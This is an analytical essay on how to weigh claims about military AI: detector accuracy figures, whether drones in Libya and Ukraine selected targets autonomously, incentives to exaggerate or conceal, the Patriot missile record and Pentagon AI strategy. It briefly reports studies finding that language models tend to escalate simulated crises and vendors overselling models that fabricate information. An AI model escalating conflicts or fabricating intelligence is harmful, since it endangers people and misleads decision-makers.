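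The Tribune's headline, *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, makes the figure sound like a rate of successful targeting. Sahni's words support only the narrower claim that the army used a predictive model and a senior officer thought it worked very well. The 94 percent figure adds little to that, and it does not show that Indian software is better than Maven's.

### How a weak detector can help a team

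Maven's defenders have a good reply to the low scores, which is that analysts check the software's labels. Members of Maven's team also told Manson that comparing algorithms with people is misleading because algorithms can search far more territory than any person could.

The detector with 15 percent precision shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose that an analyst recognises 84 percent of the targets she looks at, wrongly accepts 5 percent of other objects, and has time to examine only 585 of the 10,000 objects. If she picks them at random, she will see about six targets and recognise five. If she examines the 585 that the software flagged, she will see 90 targets and recognise about 76, which is about 15 times as many, even though most of the flagged objects are not targets. She will also accept about 25 objects that are not targets, so about three-quarters of what she passes on will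 be correct.

In Somalia, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, but during a live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Kraus also reports that in 2022, after the early failures with snow and tanks, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day. Nobody has published how many of those were correct, but the number suggests that the staff found the software worth using.

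The calculation holds only if the analyst judges each object for herself. Toh and Ayoub warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, which they say gets worse under time pressure. One officer told Manson that he agreed with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right each time. But if the analyst in the example accepted everything, only 15 percent of what she passed on would be targets, the same share as without her review. Her review also helps less if the same things fool both her and the software, as a good decoy might. She will not see the ten targets that the software missed unless she sometimes looks outside the boxes.

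The precision a team needs depends on what it does with a detection. A false alarm that sends a drone for a second look takes a few minutes. Manson told Hendrix that, according to the people she interviewed, the US military would probably accept more risk at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. A team can therefore justify using weak detectors to direct attention, as long as people have time to check the results. The most useful test would compare whole teams with and without the software, and count both the targets they found and the objects they wrongly approved.

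### Questions to ask about a published percentage

- What is it a percentage of? It could be a share of all objects, of real targets or of detections. "Error rate" is just as ambiguous, including the 10 percent that reporters have given for Lavender.
- How common were targets in the test? If half the objects were targets, the precision will be far lower in a place where targets are rare.
- Where did the test images come from? A score is more impressive if the developers had never used images from that place, season or sensor.
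- What counted as correct, and how did the testers know the right answer? On a range they can walk up to the truck. Across a border they usually can't.
- How many trials were there? Nine successes in ten and 900 in 1,000 are both 90 percent, but the first is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 percent, and the second with about 88 to 92 percent.
- Is it a measured result or the software's own confidence score?
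- Which version did they test, and when? Six updates in eight days were enough to move Maven's score by 20 points.
- How did people do on the same images in the same time, with the software and without it?

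## Whether a weapon acted on its own

A score for recognising tanks doesn't show who decided to attack one. In most claims about autonomous weapons that is the disputed point, and a video of the strike can rarely settle it. Part of the trouble is that people call a drone "autonomous" for doing very different things in the last minutes of its flight:

- It may home on a target that a person chose. The pilot marks a truck on the video screen and the software steers the drone into it. While the radio link works, the pilot can still call off the attack.
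- It may keep its lock after the link fails. A person chose the target but can no longer cancel. *Ukranian Drones*, a copy of a New York Times article, describes a strike of this kind at Borysivka in 2025. A Ukrainian drone called the Bumblebee flew on towards a building without its crew's control and hit an outside wall, while another drone filmed it. Drones with human pilots had missed the same building.
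- It may choose the target. A person sends the drone to an area, and the software searches the camera image for anything that matches a type of target, picks a match and attacks it.

In the strict sense, a drone is an autonomous weapon only if it chooses its target, and how much it is left to choose varies. The software decides much more when a drone may attack any vehicle in a district than when its crew sends it to one petrol station to hit any fuel tank there.

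### Two drones and one video

Video and wreckage may not show whether a drone selected its own target. Suppose two drones have the same camera, computer and explosive. A soldier flies one by video, marks a parked truck on her screen, and loses the radio link ten seconds before impact. The other crosses the front without a pilot to an area on its map, where its software detects a truck and steers the drone into it. A villager films both strikes, and the clips look alike, as does the wreckage.

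Other evidence could tell the drones apart, though each kind has its own weakness.

| Evidence | If the soldier chose the truck | If the software chose it | What could mislead an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted radio signals | Video and commands until ten seconds before impact | No commands while the truck was in view | A drone on a fibre-optic cable, or one flying to fixed coordinates, is silent too |
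| Code and settings | The program waits for a person to mark a target | The program attacks a match without waiting | One program may offer both modes, so the setting for that flight matters |
| Flight log | A command marking the truck | A detection, then an attack, with no command between them | The explosion may destroy the log, and its owner may withhold or alter it |
| Operators' testimony | The soldier remembers picking the truck | The crew remembers only the area | The crew may have orders, or good reasons, to lie |

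A flight log is the best of these four kinds of evidence because it records that particular flight, while code shows what the drone could do on any flight. Intercepts are useful only if someone was listening at the right moment, since neither drone transmits during the last ten seconds. Outsiders seldom have any of the four and usually start with the villager's video.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that a weapon chose its own human targets concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at a target and explodes. STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes it. The claim comes from two paragraphs in the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). They describe the retreat of Khalifa Haftar's forces in spring 2020. Those forces had been attacking Tripoli for a year before the UN-backed government there drove them back with the help of Turkish weapons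 and advisers.

The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

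Most readers took more from this than the panel wrote. The sentence lists ordinary piloted drones "or" the Kargu-2, so it doesn't attribute any particular attack to either. "Without requiring" describes how someone had set up the weapons, and a drone that can operate without a radio link may still have one. The panel gave no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 attack.

The UN report also did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Its next paragraph uses the words "significant casualties", but they refer to Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. James Vincent of The Verge applied them to Haftar's forces in general. His otherwise careful article is now part of Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the laws of war. Jack McDonald, a war-studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were also firing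 in this battle, so it would be hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

The published evidence for autonomy is thin. A single footnote covers the whole account of the campaign. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and commentary on social media, but doesn't link any of them to the sentence on the Kargu-2. The annex on the weapon is a one-page infographic. The panel identified the Kargu-2 in Libya on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, and travelled there in late November, long after the retreat. It complained that Turkey had either not replied or not replied in detail. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, on the French military site Theatrum Belli, objects that, without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could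 assert that they were fully autonomous.

The panel also had little need to find out whether the drones acted on their own. It was monitoring an arms embargo, which Turkey would have broken by sending Kargu-2s to Libya even if soldiers had steered every one by hand.

The press noticed the passage in late May 2021. Trimble's *UN*, in Aviation Week, reported that a quadcopter "may have" attacked in fully autonomous mode, but its headline stated this as fact. The headline *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, preserved by News Sniffer, kept the doubt about autonomy. Experts disagreed about what the panel meant. Zak Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought its wording "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to pick targets. McDonald thought the drone could have operated that way, but that nobody outside knew whether it had. The legal scholar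 Hitoshi Nasu noted in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed people without supervision.

### The denials and the brochure

STM and Turkish officials denied the claim, but their denials addressed different things. According to The EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the strike. Güleryüz was better placed to know how STM had designed the drone than how Turkish or Libyan crews had used it.

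His account is partly compatible with the panel's. If an operator marks a target and presses the button, the drone could complete the attack without a link, which is all that "without requiring data connectivity" means. The accounts conflict over the word "find", which implies that the drone looks for a target after launch. An operator also can't cancel an attack once the link is gone.

İsmail Demir, who then ran Turkey's defence-industry agency, also denied that the drone attacked autonomously. But he conceded, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites Turkish military sources who said that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya on multiple occasions, though never with permission for AI to select targets. The sources' admission that the drones flew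 in Libya is much stronger evidence than their denial that AI was allowed to select targets. The denial protected Turkey, whereas the admission hurt its position because the UN embargo on Libya forbade it to send weapons there.

STM's earlier marketing gave readers good reason to believe the panel. The company advertised onboard machine-learning algorithms that could "effectively respond against stationary or mobile targets", and it gave a vehicle and a person as examples of targets. In a 2025 STM press release, Güleryüz called a new version of the Kargu "fully autonomous". That version carries a sensor for homing on radio transmissions, and STM had tested it against small drones, so the phrase doesn't prove that his earlier denial was false, but it does show that STM uses the word "autonomous" loosely in its marketing.

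It is well established that Kargu-2 drones flew in Libya, and they could probably recognise and follow moving objects. It is unknown whether one ever picked a target there without an operator.

### Taking a weapon apart

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that even examining a weapon's insides will not always show what it can and cannot do. An engineer with a captured Kargu-2 might therefore have been unable to tell whether it had acted on its own.

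Wreckage may not show whether a weapon acted on its own. The parts are the same whether or not the software waits for a person to approve an attack. The owner may have encrypted the software, or the explosion may have wrecked the memory. If engineers recover a trained recognition program, it consists largely of millions of numbers, and they have to run it on test images to learn what it detects. The crew may also have switched between modes from one flight to the next.

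UNIDIR's other argument is about what "autonomous" means. If the Kargu-2 only locked on to objects in its video, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile than to a killer robot. Even if it searched for targets itself, people had programmed its mission, which UNIDIR counts as a form of human control. Two engineers could therefore agree on how the software worked and still disagree about whether to call the weapon autonomous.

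The practical part of the argument is strongest when investigators have only hardware. If they also have readable software, as they sometimes have in the war in Ukraine, they can at least establish what the drone was able to do.

### Lock-on in Ukraine, 2023 to 2025

Russia and Ukraine have increasingly worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. That autumn, Russia boasted that its Lancet drone could track targets, and Ukraine made the same claim about its Saker Scout.

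*The revolution that wasn't*, published by Breaking Defense in February 2024, reported that despite the boasts, neither drone had made a measurable difference after more than four months at the front. Much of the evidence was video from Lancet operators' screens, which often showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". The journalist David Hambling noticed that the box and the words had disappeared from recent clips and concluded that Russia had withdrawn the software. Experts Breaking Defense consulted found this plausible. But the clips could not show whether the software had ever steered the drone or had only highlighted the target for its pilot. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

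The claim about lock-on has since become much stronger. A second drone filmed the Bumblebee's attack at Borysivka, and the Times reported what the Bumblebee's crew could and could not control. By August 2026, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) was describing both armies as using automatic lock-on at scale, after an operator has chosen the target.

Claims of full autonomy did not improve at the same pace. In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute judged that Russian systems, like Ukrainian ones, were still mainly under operators' control, despite their developers' claims. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and found that human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack.

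### Computers in the wreckage

More recent claims often begin with a part recovered from debris. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. The Jetson Orin is a small computer that can run image-recognition software on live video. The agency said only that the part "may indicate" that the missile uses AI (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *War&Sanctions*, 2026).

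A weapon's processor shows little more than the upper limit of what its software could do. If a drone carries only a simple flight controller, it can't search video for trucks, so a claim that it chose its own target is probably false. If it carries a Jetson Orin, it has the computing power to choose a target. But it could also use the same computer to navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, or to hold a lock on a target a pilot picked.

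Missing parts can be more informative. A drone with neither a radio antenna nor a fibre-optic cable has no remote pilot, so it must be flying to a place that someone programmed before launch, choosing its own target, or doing some of both. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* applied this reasoning to the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukraine had recovered. The V2U lacked the parts an operator would need to control it, and it had enough computing power to run recognition software. Observers had also seen V2Us fly where jamming was heavy, apparently pick targets independently, and coordinate in groups using markings on the aircraft. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. "Likely" is fair because, although the missing parts show that nobody was steering, the claim that the drone picked its own targets depends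 on how observers interpreted its behaviour. The best sign that it did would be a hit on something that moved or arrived after launch, since fixed coordinates could not explain it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case so far is an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided the drone. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a syndicated copy of that report, attributes the finding to drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and a forensic team that examined the wreckage.

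The drones had cameras but no antennas, and Meduza adds that none of the group of about six was transmitting, so nobody was flying them by radio. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers. The one in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they found terrain images on it, which the drone could use to stay on course. They also said they could tell from its code which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise, including propane tanks. Nobody published readable software like this in the Libyan case. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code is better proof, because a drone could use the module only to navigate.

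Almost all of this comes from one side in the war. Times reporters saw the debris of two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. That is an independent check on the hardware, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials. Their account is still much more convincing than an anonymous claim, because it is specific and any outside laboratory could test it if Ukraine handed over a module. A flight log would also help, by showing whether the recognition software was running when the drone came down.

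The headline of Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) is defensible, but a reader could easily imagine a drone that roamed the city looking for people. A person made part of the decision about what to hit. According to experts and officials, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target once it got close. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The drone crashed before it reached any propane tank. It killed three people, but no evidence suggests that its software selected them.

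Other Ukrainian testimony fits the finding. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, said in September that Russia was ahead of Ukraine in AI drones and that V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Ukrainian officials rarely gain by praising Russian weapons, although such a warning can help win money for Ukraine's own. The claim that Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with drones that no one was steering is now well supported. There is also good evidence that the drones' software picks the final target at a site people chose, though it would be stronger if someone outside Ukraine had examined the code.

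### What Ukrainian developers say

Ukrainian companies have described their own drones with varying restraint. SkyFall, a large manufacturer, makes an interceptor called the P1-Sun Long, which uses AI to find and knock down the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. A press report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026) gives the company's count as dozens of AI-assisted hits since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions. This count is easy to believe because a company selling drones would normally prefer to report a bigger number. "AI-assisted" is also a weaker claim than "autonomous", since a person may still choose which Shahed to attack.

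Ukraine is also working on full autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that its forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. His claim deserves a good deal of confidence because he was in a position to know and the admission is in tension with Ukraine's official position. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine officially fields no system that can select and attack targets without a person. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

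In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier a team had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar and let them switch to a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all," and describes the drones as his own. But Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that his current company, Aero Center, took no part in the test, so it is not clear how much of it he saw himself.

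If the account is accurate, these drones had far more freedom than the one in Zaporizhzhia, and their targets were people. Kokhanovskyy is the only known source, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the story. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* points out that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, so the government had reason not to confirm it. The article also reports that officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke described talks with companies about loosening the rules, which gives a drone developer an interest in showing that the technology works.

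The test is quite plausible. Software that detects people in video was common by 2024, and a team willing to accept mistakes could have connected it to a quadcopter's steering. It is harder to establish that the quadcopters killed anyone. They sent back no video, and the team inferred the result when piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Artillery and ordinary drones were also killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar, so the bodies alone don't show that the quadcopters were responsible. Pictures of the same ground from just before the quadcopters arrived would have made the inference much stronger.

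## Why governments and companies exaggerate or conceal

Kokhanovskyy had a reason to describe the Chasiv Yar test, while the Ukrainian government had a reason not to confirm it. Most people who speak about military AI also care what listeners believe, which leads some to exaggerate and others to keep quiet. Readers can rarely check a claim themselves, but they can often work out what the speaker stands to gain and how hard it would have been to make the claim if it were false.

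### Cheap talk and costly signals

In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. A defence minister who wants rivals to fear his drones will call them autonomous whether or not they are, so listeners learn nothing about the drones from what he says.

A costly signal is an action that would cost the speaker more if the claim were false. It separates honest speakers from bluffers when

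cost if true < benefit of being believed < cost if false

Suppose a company will make $50 million if a buyer believes its detector works. The company could offer a trial in which the buyer's engineers choose the terrain, hide the vehicles and count the misses. The trial might cost the company $5 million if the detector is good, but a company with a bad detector would first have to build a good one to pass, for perhaps $200 million. Only a company with a good detector gains by offering the trial, so the offer is evidence that the detector works even before the trial begins.

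Expense alone doesn't make a display informative. The Beijing parade must have cost a great deal, but driving a mock-up past the stands costs no more than driving a working vehicle. Some statements, though, are informative because lying is risky. An executive who misstates revenue to investors may face a lawsuit, and a general who gives Congress a number knows that auditors may ask for the records.

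Statements that carry no penalty for lying can also be informative if the speaker and the listener want the same thing. An analyst who warns the next shift that the software mistakes sheds for trucks has no reason to lie. This is why people are often more candid in internal documents than in press releases, although they also exaggerate to colleagues.

### When states reveal a weapon

A military with a secret weapon has to choose between surprise and deterrence, because a weapon can't deter rivals who don't know about it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state should reveal a capability when it gains more from deterrence and other political effects than it loses on the battlefield by giving up some surprise. In their account, this depends mainly on how unique the capability is and how the rival is likely to respond. A state can reveal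 a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and the rival would struggle to find a countermeasure, but it should hide one that has no substitute and that the rival could easily counter.

An earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), describes one capability that the United States concealed and one that it revealed. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly developed CANOPY WING, a programme to interfere electronically with Soviet military command. American officials kept quiet about it because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted the radio conversations of Soviet air-defence crews. This ability was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their radio procedures.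 Revealing it allowed the administration to show that Moscow had lied.

A state could instead announce that it has the weapon without offering proof. Green and Long expect rivals to disbelieve such an announcement, because a state without the weapon could make it too. They think a better compromise is to reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works, if necessary by deception. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth was real while feeding them misleading technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes a similar point without the deception: a navy can convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance and still keep the missile's technical data secret.

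An official disclosure can be true in its main claim and deliberately false in its details. States may also want rivals to overreact. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* notes that a disclosure can provoke competitors into spending money on defences against something they only partly understand.

### Does the argument fit software?

In 2016, before Maven began, Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI, described its policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Officials can do both with the same piece of software. An enemy gains little from learning that Maven exists, but a lot from learning which nets or weather conditions defeat its detectors, because nets are cheap. So if Green and Long are right, officials should boast about scale and say little about accuracy. Pentagon officials have indeed announced user numbers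 and strike totals but hardly any error rates. But officials embarrassed by poor software would do the same, so their silence doesn't show whether the software is good.

The argument fits less well where software changes quickly. After a spy ring told the Soviets that the US Navy could track their submarines, the United States needed years to recover some of that ability. Maven's team retrained its models overnight in 2022. Hiding a flaw is worth less if developers can fix it within days, although an enemy can change its camouflage just as quickly. A demonstration of the software also goes out of date within days.

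Software is also hard to display. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck. American ships looked weaker because they kept their missiles inside the hull, though their technology was far superior. Software is even less visible, so a state that wants its AI to deter others has to show them something else, such as drones, budgets or numbers of targets struck, all of which are weak evidence of how well the software works.

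Some military AI isn't distinctive either. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries can copy the reasoning of the commercial models behind the Pentagon's systems without breaking into the Pentagon, because companies have released those models to the public. If so, the Pentagon would lose little surprise by naming the models. It has more reason to hide the data it uses to train its own models, such as its images of Chinese warships.

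The United States has disclosed only part of its plan to defend Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, has spoken publicly of a "hellscape" of autonomous and other craft that could hold off a Chinese invasion for a month. Manson told Bateman about two of the programmes behind such plans, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and the armed jet ski, called Whiplash. Little about either was public before Manson's book. People had heard the threat meant to deter China, but they had not heard that target recognition on the drones was failing.

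Green and Long treat the state as a single decision-maker that weighs deterrence against surprise. This leaves out many of the people who make public claims about military AI, who often have other concerns, such as a contract, a budget or a protest by their own staff.

### Who gains from which claim

| Speaker | Reasons to exaggerate | Reasons to conceal or play down |
|---|---|---|
| Militaries | To deter rivals, win budgets and reassure their own troops | To hide weaknesses from enemies, and errors from courts, legislators and the press |
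| Vendors | To win contracts and attract investors | To protect trade secrets, and to avoid protests by staff or customers |
| Analysts who study a rival state | A missed threat embarrasses them more than a false alarm, and a strong rival helps their own side ask for money | To make their own side's forces look superior |
| Critics | AI's part in a death attracts attention, and a weapon already in use makes a better case for a ban than a forecast does | Opponents of military spending gain if people think the software doesn't work |

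These motives don't show that anyone is lying, but they help readers recognise statements against interest, which harm the speaker's position if people believe them. Such statements deserve more weight. For example, Turkish military sources admitted that Kargu-2 drones had flown in Libya.

Rival states also choose much of what the analysts studying them see. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* describes how China and Russia disclose selected advanced weapons so that other countries will revise their military assessments. Holmes gives the example of China's newer destroyers, which resemble American ships with the Aegis combat system. Some Chinese specialists call them "China Aegis", but outsiders can't establish in peacetime whether they perform as well.

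The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) finds exaggeration on both sides of the debate. Some vendors marketed language models as able to replace human analysts immediately in sensitive intelligence work, without adequately accounting for the models' tendency to make things up. Some critics warned that language models tend to escalate crises, often to nuclear war, but based this on tests of unmodified commercial models. The article reports its own study, in which simple instructions such as "be cautious" made the models significantly less aggressive. The article is defending its own findings here, and it isn't wholly reassuring that a model needs such an instruction. But a test of an unmodified model is, as the article argues, weak evidence about a system that a military has adapted.

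*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies use unverifiable claims about AI and talk of an arms race with China to get weaker safety standards accepted for military systems. It also argues that military AI has had little definable success so far. Other critics warn that the same technology is dangerously effective. Both could be right about different systems, so readers should check which system each critic means.

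### The Patriot missile

The official success rate for Patriot missiles in the 1991 Gulf War fell sharply once people examined the evidence. US forces used Patriots to try to shoot down the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The Patriot was not AI in today's sense, but its computer helped to assess how well it performed. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) traces most of the official success rates in this table. The last row comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress.

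| When | Share of Scuds that Patriots stopped | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 100% | US officials |
| After the war | 96%, later 80% | US officials, at first in testimony to Congress |
| February 1992 | About 70% | The Army's Patriot project manager |
| April 1992 | Up to 52%, with high confidence in only 25% | The Army, after redoing its study |
| September 1992 | Strong evidence for about 9% | GAO |

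Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded US forces in the war, put the record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42. The committee thought that many of the people who made such claims, including Bush and Schwarzkopf, probably didn't know they were false and were repeating good news from their subordinates.

The errors began with the Patriot's computer, which reported a "probable kill" when a Patriot exploded near the Scud's calculated position. The computer could not detect whether the explosion had damaged anything, and it could record a probable kill even if the Patriot had exploded at six times the maximum distance from which it could destroy a warhead. Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and crews fired at least 45 percent of the Patriots at debris or false targets.

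The Army then made matters worse when it compiled the results. In *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) told Congress on behalf of GAO how the project manager had arrived at 70 percent. One source was a spreadsheet that an officer had filled in from telephone calls so that his staff could follow the war. In several cases, the number of warheads that crews reported destroying exceeded the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The other source was a draft report by one engineer, who had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and often reached impact sites after people had filled in the craters. The report counted a warhead as destroyed unless someone had found damage on the ground, although some units had never looked. The definition of success also included Scuds that a Patriot had only pushed off course.

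The evaluators also had a stake in the result. The Army's small team came from the Patriot project office, related Army offices and the manufacturer, Raytheon, which the Army paid $520,000 for its analysis. Davis reported that the project office had noticed some of the flaws itself and had held back the briefing. But Army officials redid the study only after the committee's staff began to investigate.

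The final 9 percent measures how good the records were, so the true success rate could have been higher. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 percent of engagements. In another 16 percent the evidence was weaker, such as radar data that showed a Patriot coming close. These two groups make up the 25 percent in which the Army had high confidence. GAO concluded that the data needed to determine the success rate did not exist.

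The Army's best-known critic had weak evidence as well. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage of about 25 attempts and concluded that nearly all the Patriots had missed by hundreds of metres. Another expert, Peter Zimmerman, replied that a Scud travels 35 metres between video frames, so a hit can look like a miss. That distance is too small to explain misses of hundreds of metres, but other experts told GAO (1992) that the footage was also poor in quality, did not show depth, and was not a reliable way to count hits. Postol was right that the official figures were unsupported, but the footage could not establish the true number of hits.

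Officials also oversold weapons other than the Patriot. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, unverifiable or inconsistent with the data. In 1992 Time reported internal studies which suggested that the F-117 stealth aircraft had hit its targets 60 percent of the time, not 90. Time still called the air campaign the most accurate in history, which suggests that even badly exaggerated claims described a real advance.

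### The Pentagon's AI strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He launched an AI strategy three days later, according to The Nation (2026). In the Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, officials promised to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". They named seven leading projects, including Open Arsenal, which is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years". The release contains no test results and no figure for how long that process takes now, so most of what it describes belongs to the proposed stage.

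Some critics dismissed the strategy as "AI peacocking", a display meant to impress. But any government can issue a press release, whatever its actual capabilities, while a peacock's tail is hard to fake. Biologists use the tail as a standard example of a costly signal because a sick bird can't grow a good one.

Officials also adjusted their account of the present to suit the argument. The release refers to extending America's lead in military AI. But *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, has stressed that the department historically under-deployed AI. Both statements could be true, since a country can lead and still do less than it should. Officials can use the claim of a lead to deter China and the claim of neglect to win money and authority at home.

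The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) offers the best reply to the charge of peacocking, arguing that the strategy was not "just another vision document". The strategy gave every military department, command and agency thirty days to name at least three projects that would follow the leading ones. It also set up a monthly board that could waive the department's own rules on matters such as testing and contracting. Outsiders with access could check whether officials met these deadlines, so the orders are better evidence of intent than the strategy's rhetoric. The institute concedes that the plan could still fail if the department doesn't enforce it.

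By August the orders had made some difference. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an article for War on the Rocks, credit the strategy with much of the Pentagon's progress in removing barriers to AI, but they doubt that the department can evaluate what it deploys. The charge of peacocking was therefore wrong about the department's intentions but is still fair about the results it promised. The waivers also make later claims harder to judge. If the board waives tests, the Pentagon will have fewer results to support its claims, and readers will have to take more of them on trust.

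Critics of the strategy also became more certain. In February an essay in Inkstick said that the Pentagon's haste "raises serious questions" about performance, price and accountability. A nearly identical passage in The Nation in April said the haste would "almost certainly" lead to flawed weapons and exorbitant prices. The prediction may be right, but two months was hardly long enough to test it.

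### How Google's part in Maven came out

In 2017 Google wanted to keep its work on the Pentagon's Maven project quiet. The Pentagon had hired it through another company, ECS Federal. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), the terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the government, assured colleagues that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval.

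Google's staff disagreed about how much to reveal, and the company announced nothing. Black thought the news "will eventually get out" and wanted to release it on Google's terms. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business, worried about the company's image. Business Insider quotes her advice on publicity: "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI."

Conger and Cameron published the first account of the project, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, in March 2018, after employees discussed it on an internal mailing list and some of them talked to reporters. A Pentagon spokesperson refused to name any contractor. Google said that it was providing open-source software for a pilot project, that the software flagged images for people to review, and that it was "for non-offensive uses only". The last phrase could be true of the software itself, which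 labelled objects and did not fire weapons, but it left out what the military might do with the labels.

Google also played down the contract's value. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million. In the leaked emails, Black had put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. The $9 million and the $15 million may count different things, and the $250 million was a forecast by a sales executive with reasons to be optimistic. Still, Greene described a much smaller project to worried employees than Black had described to the sales team.

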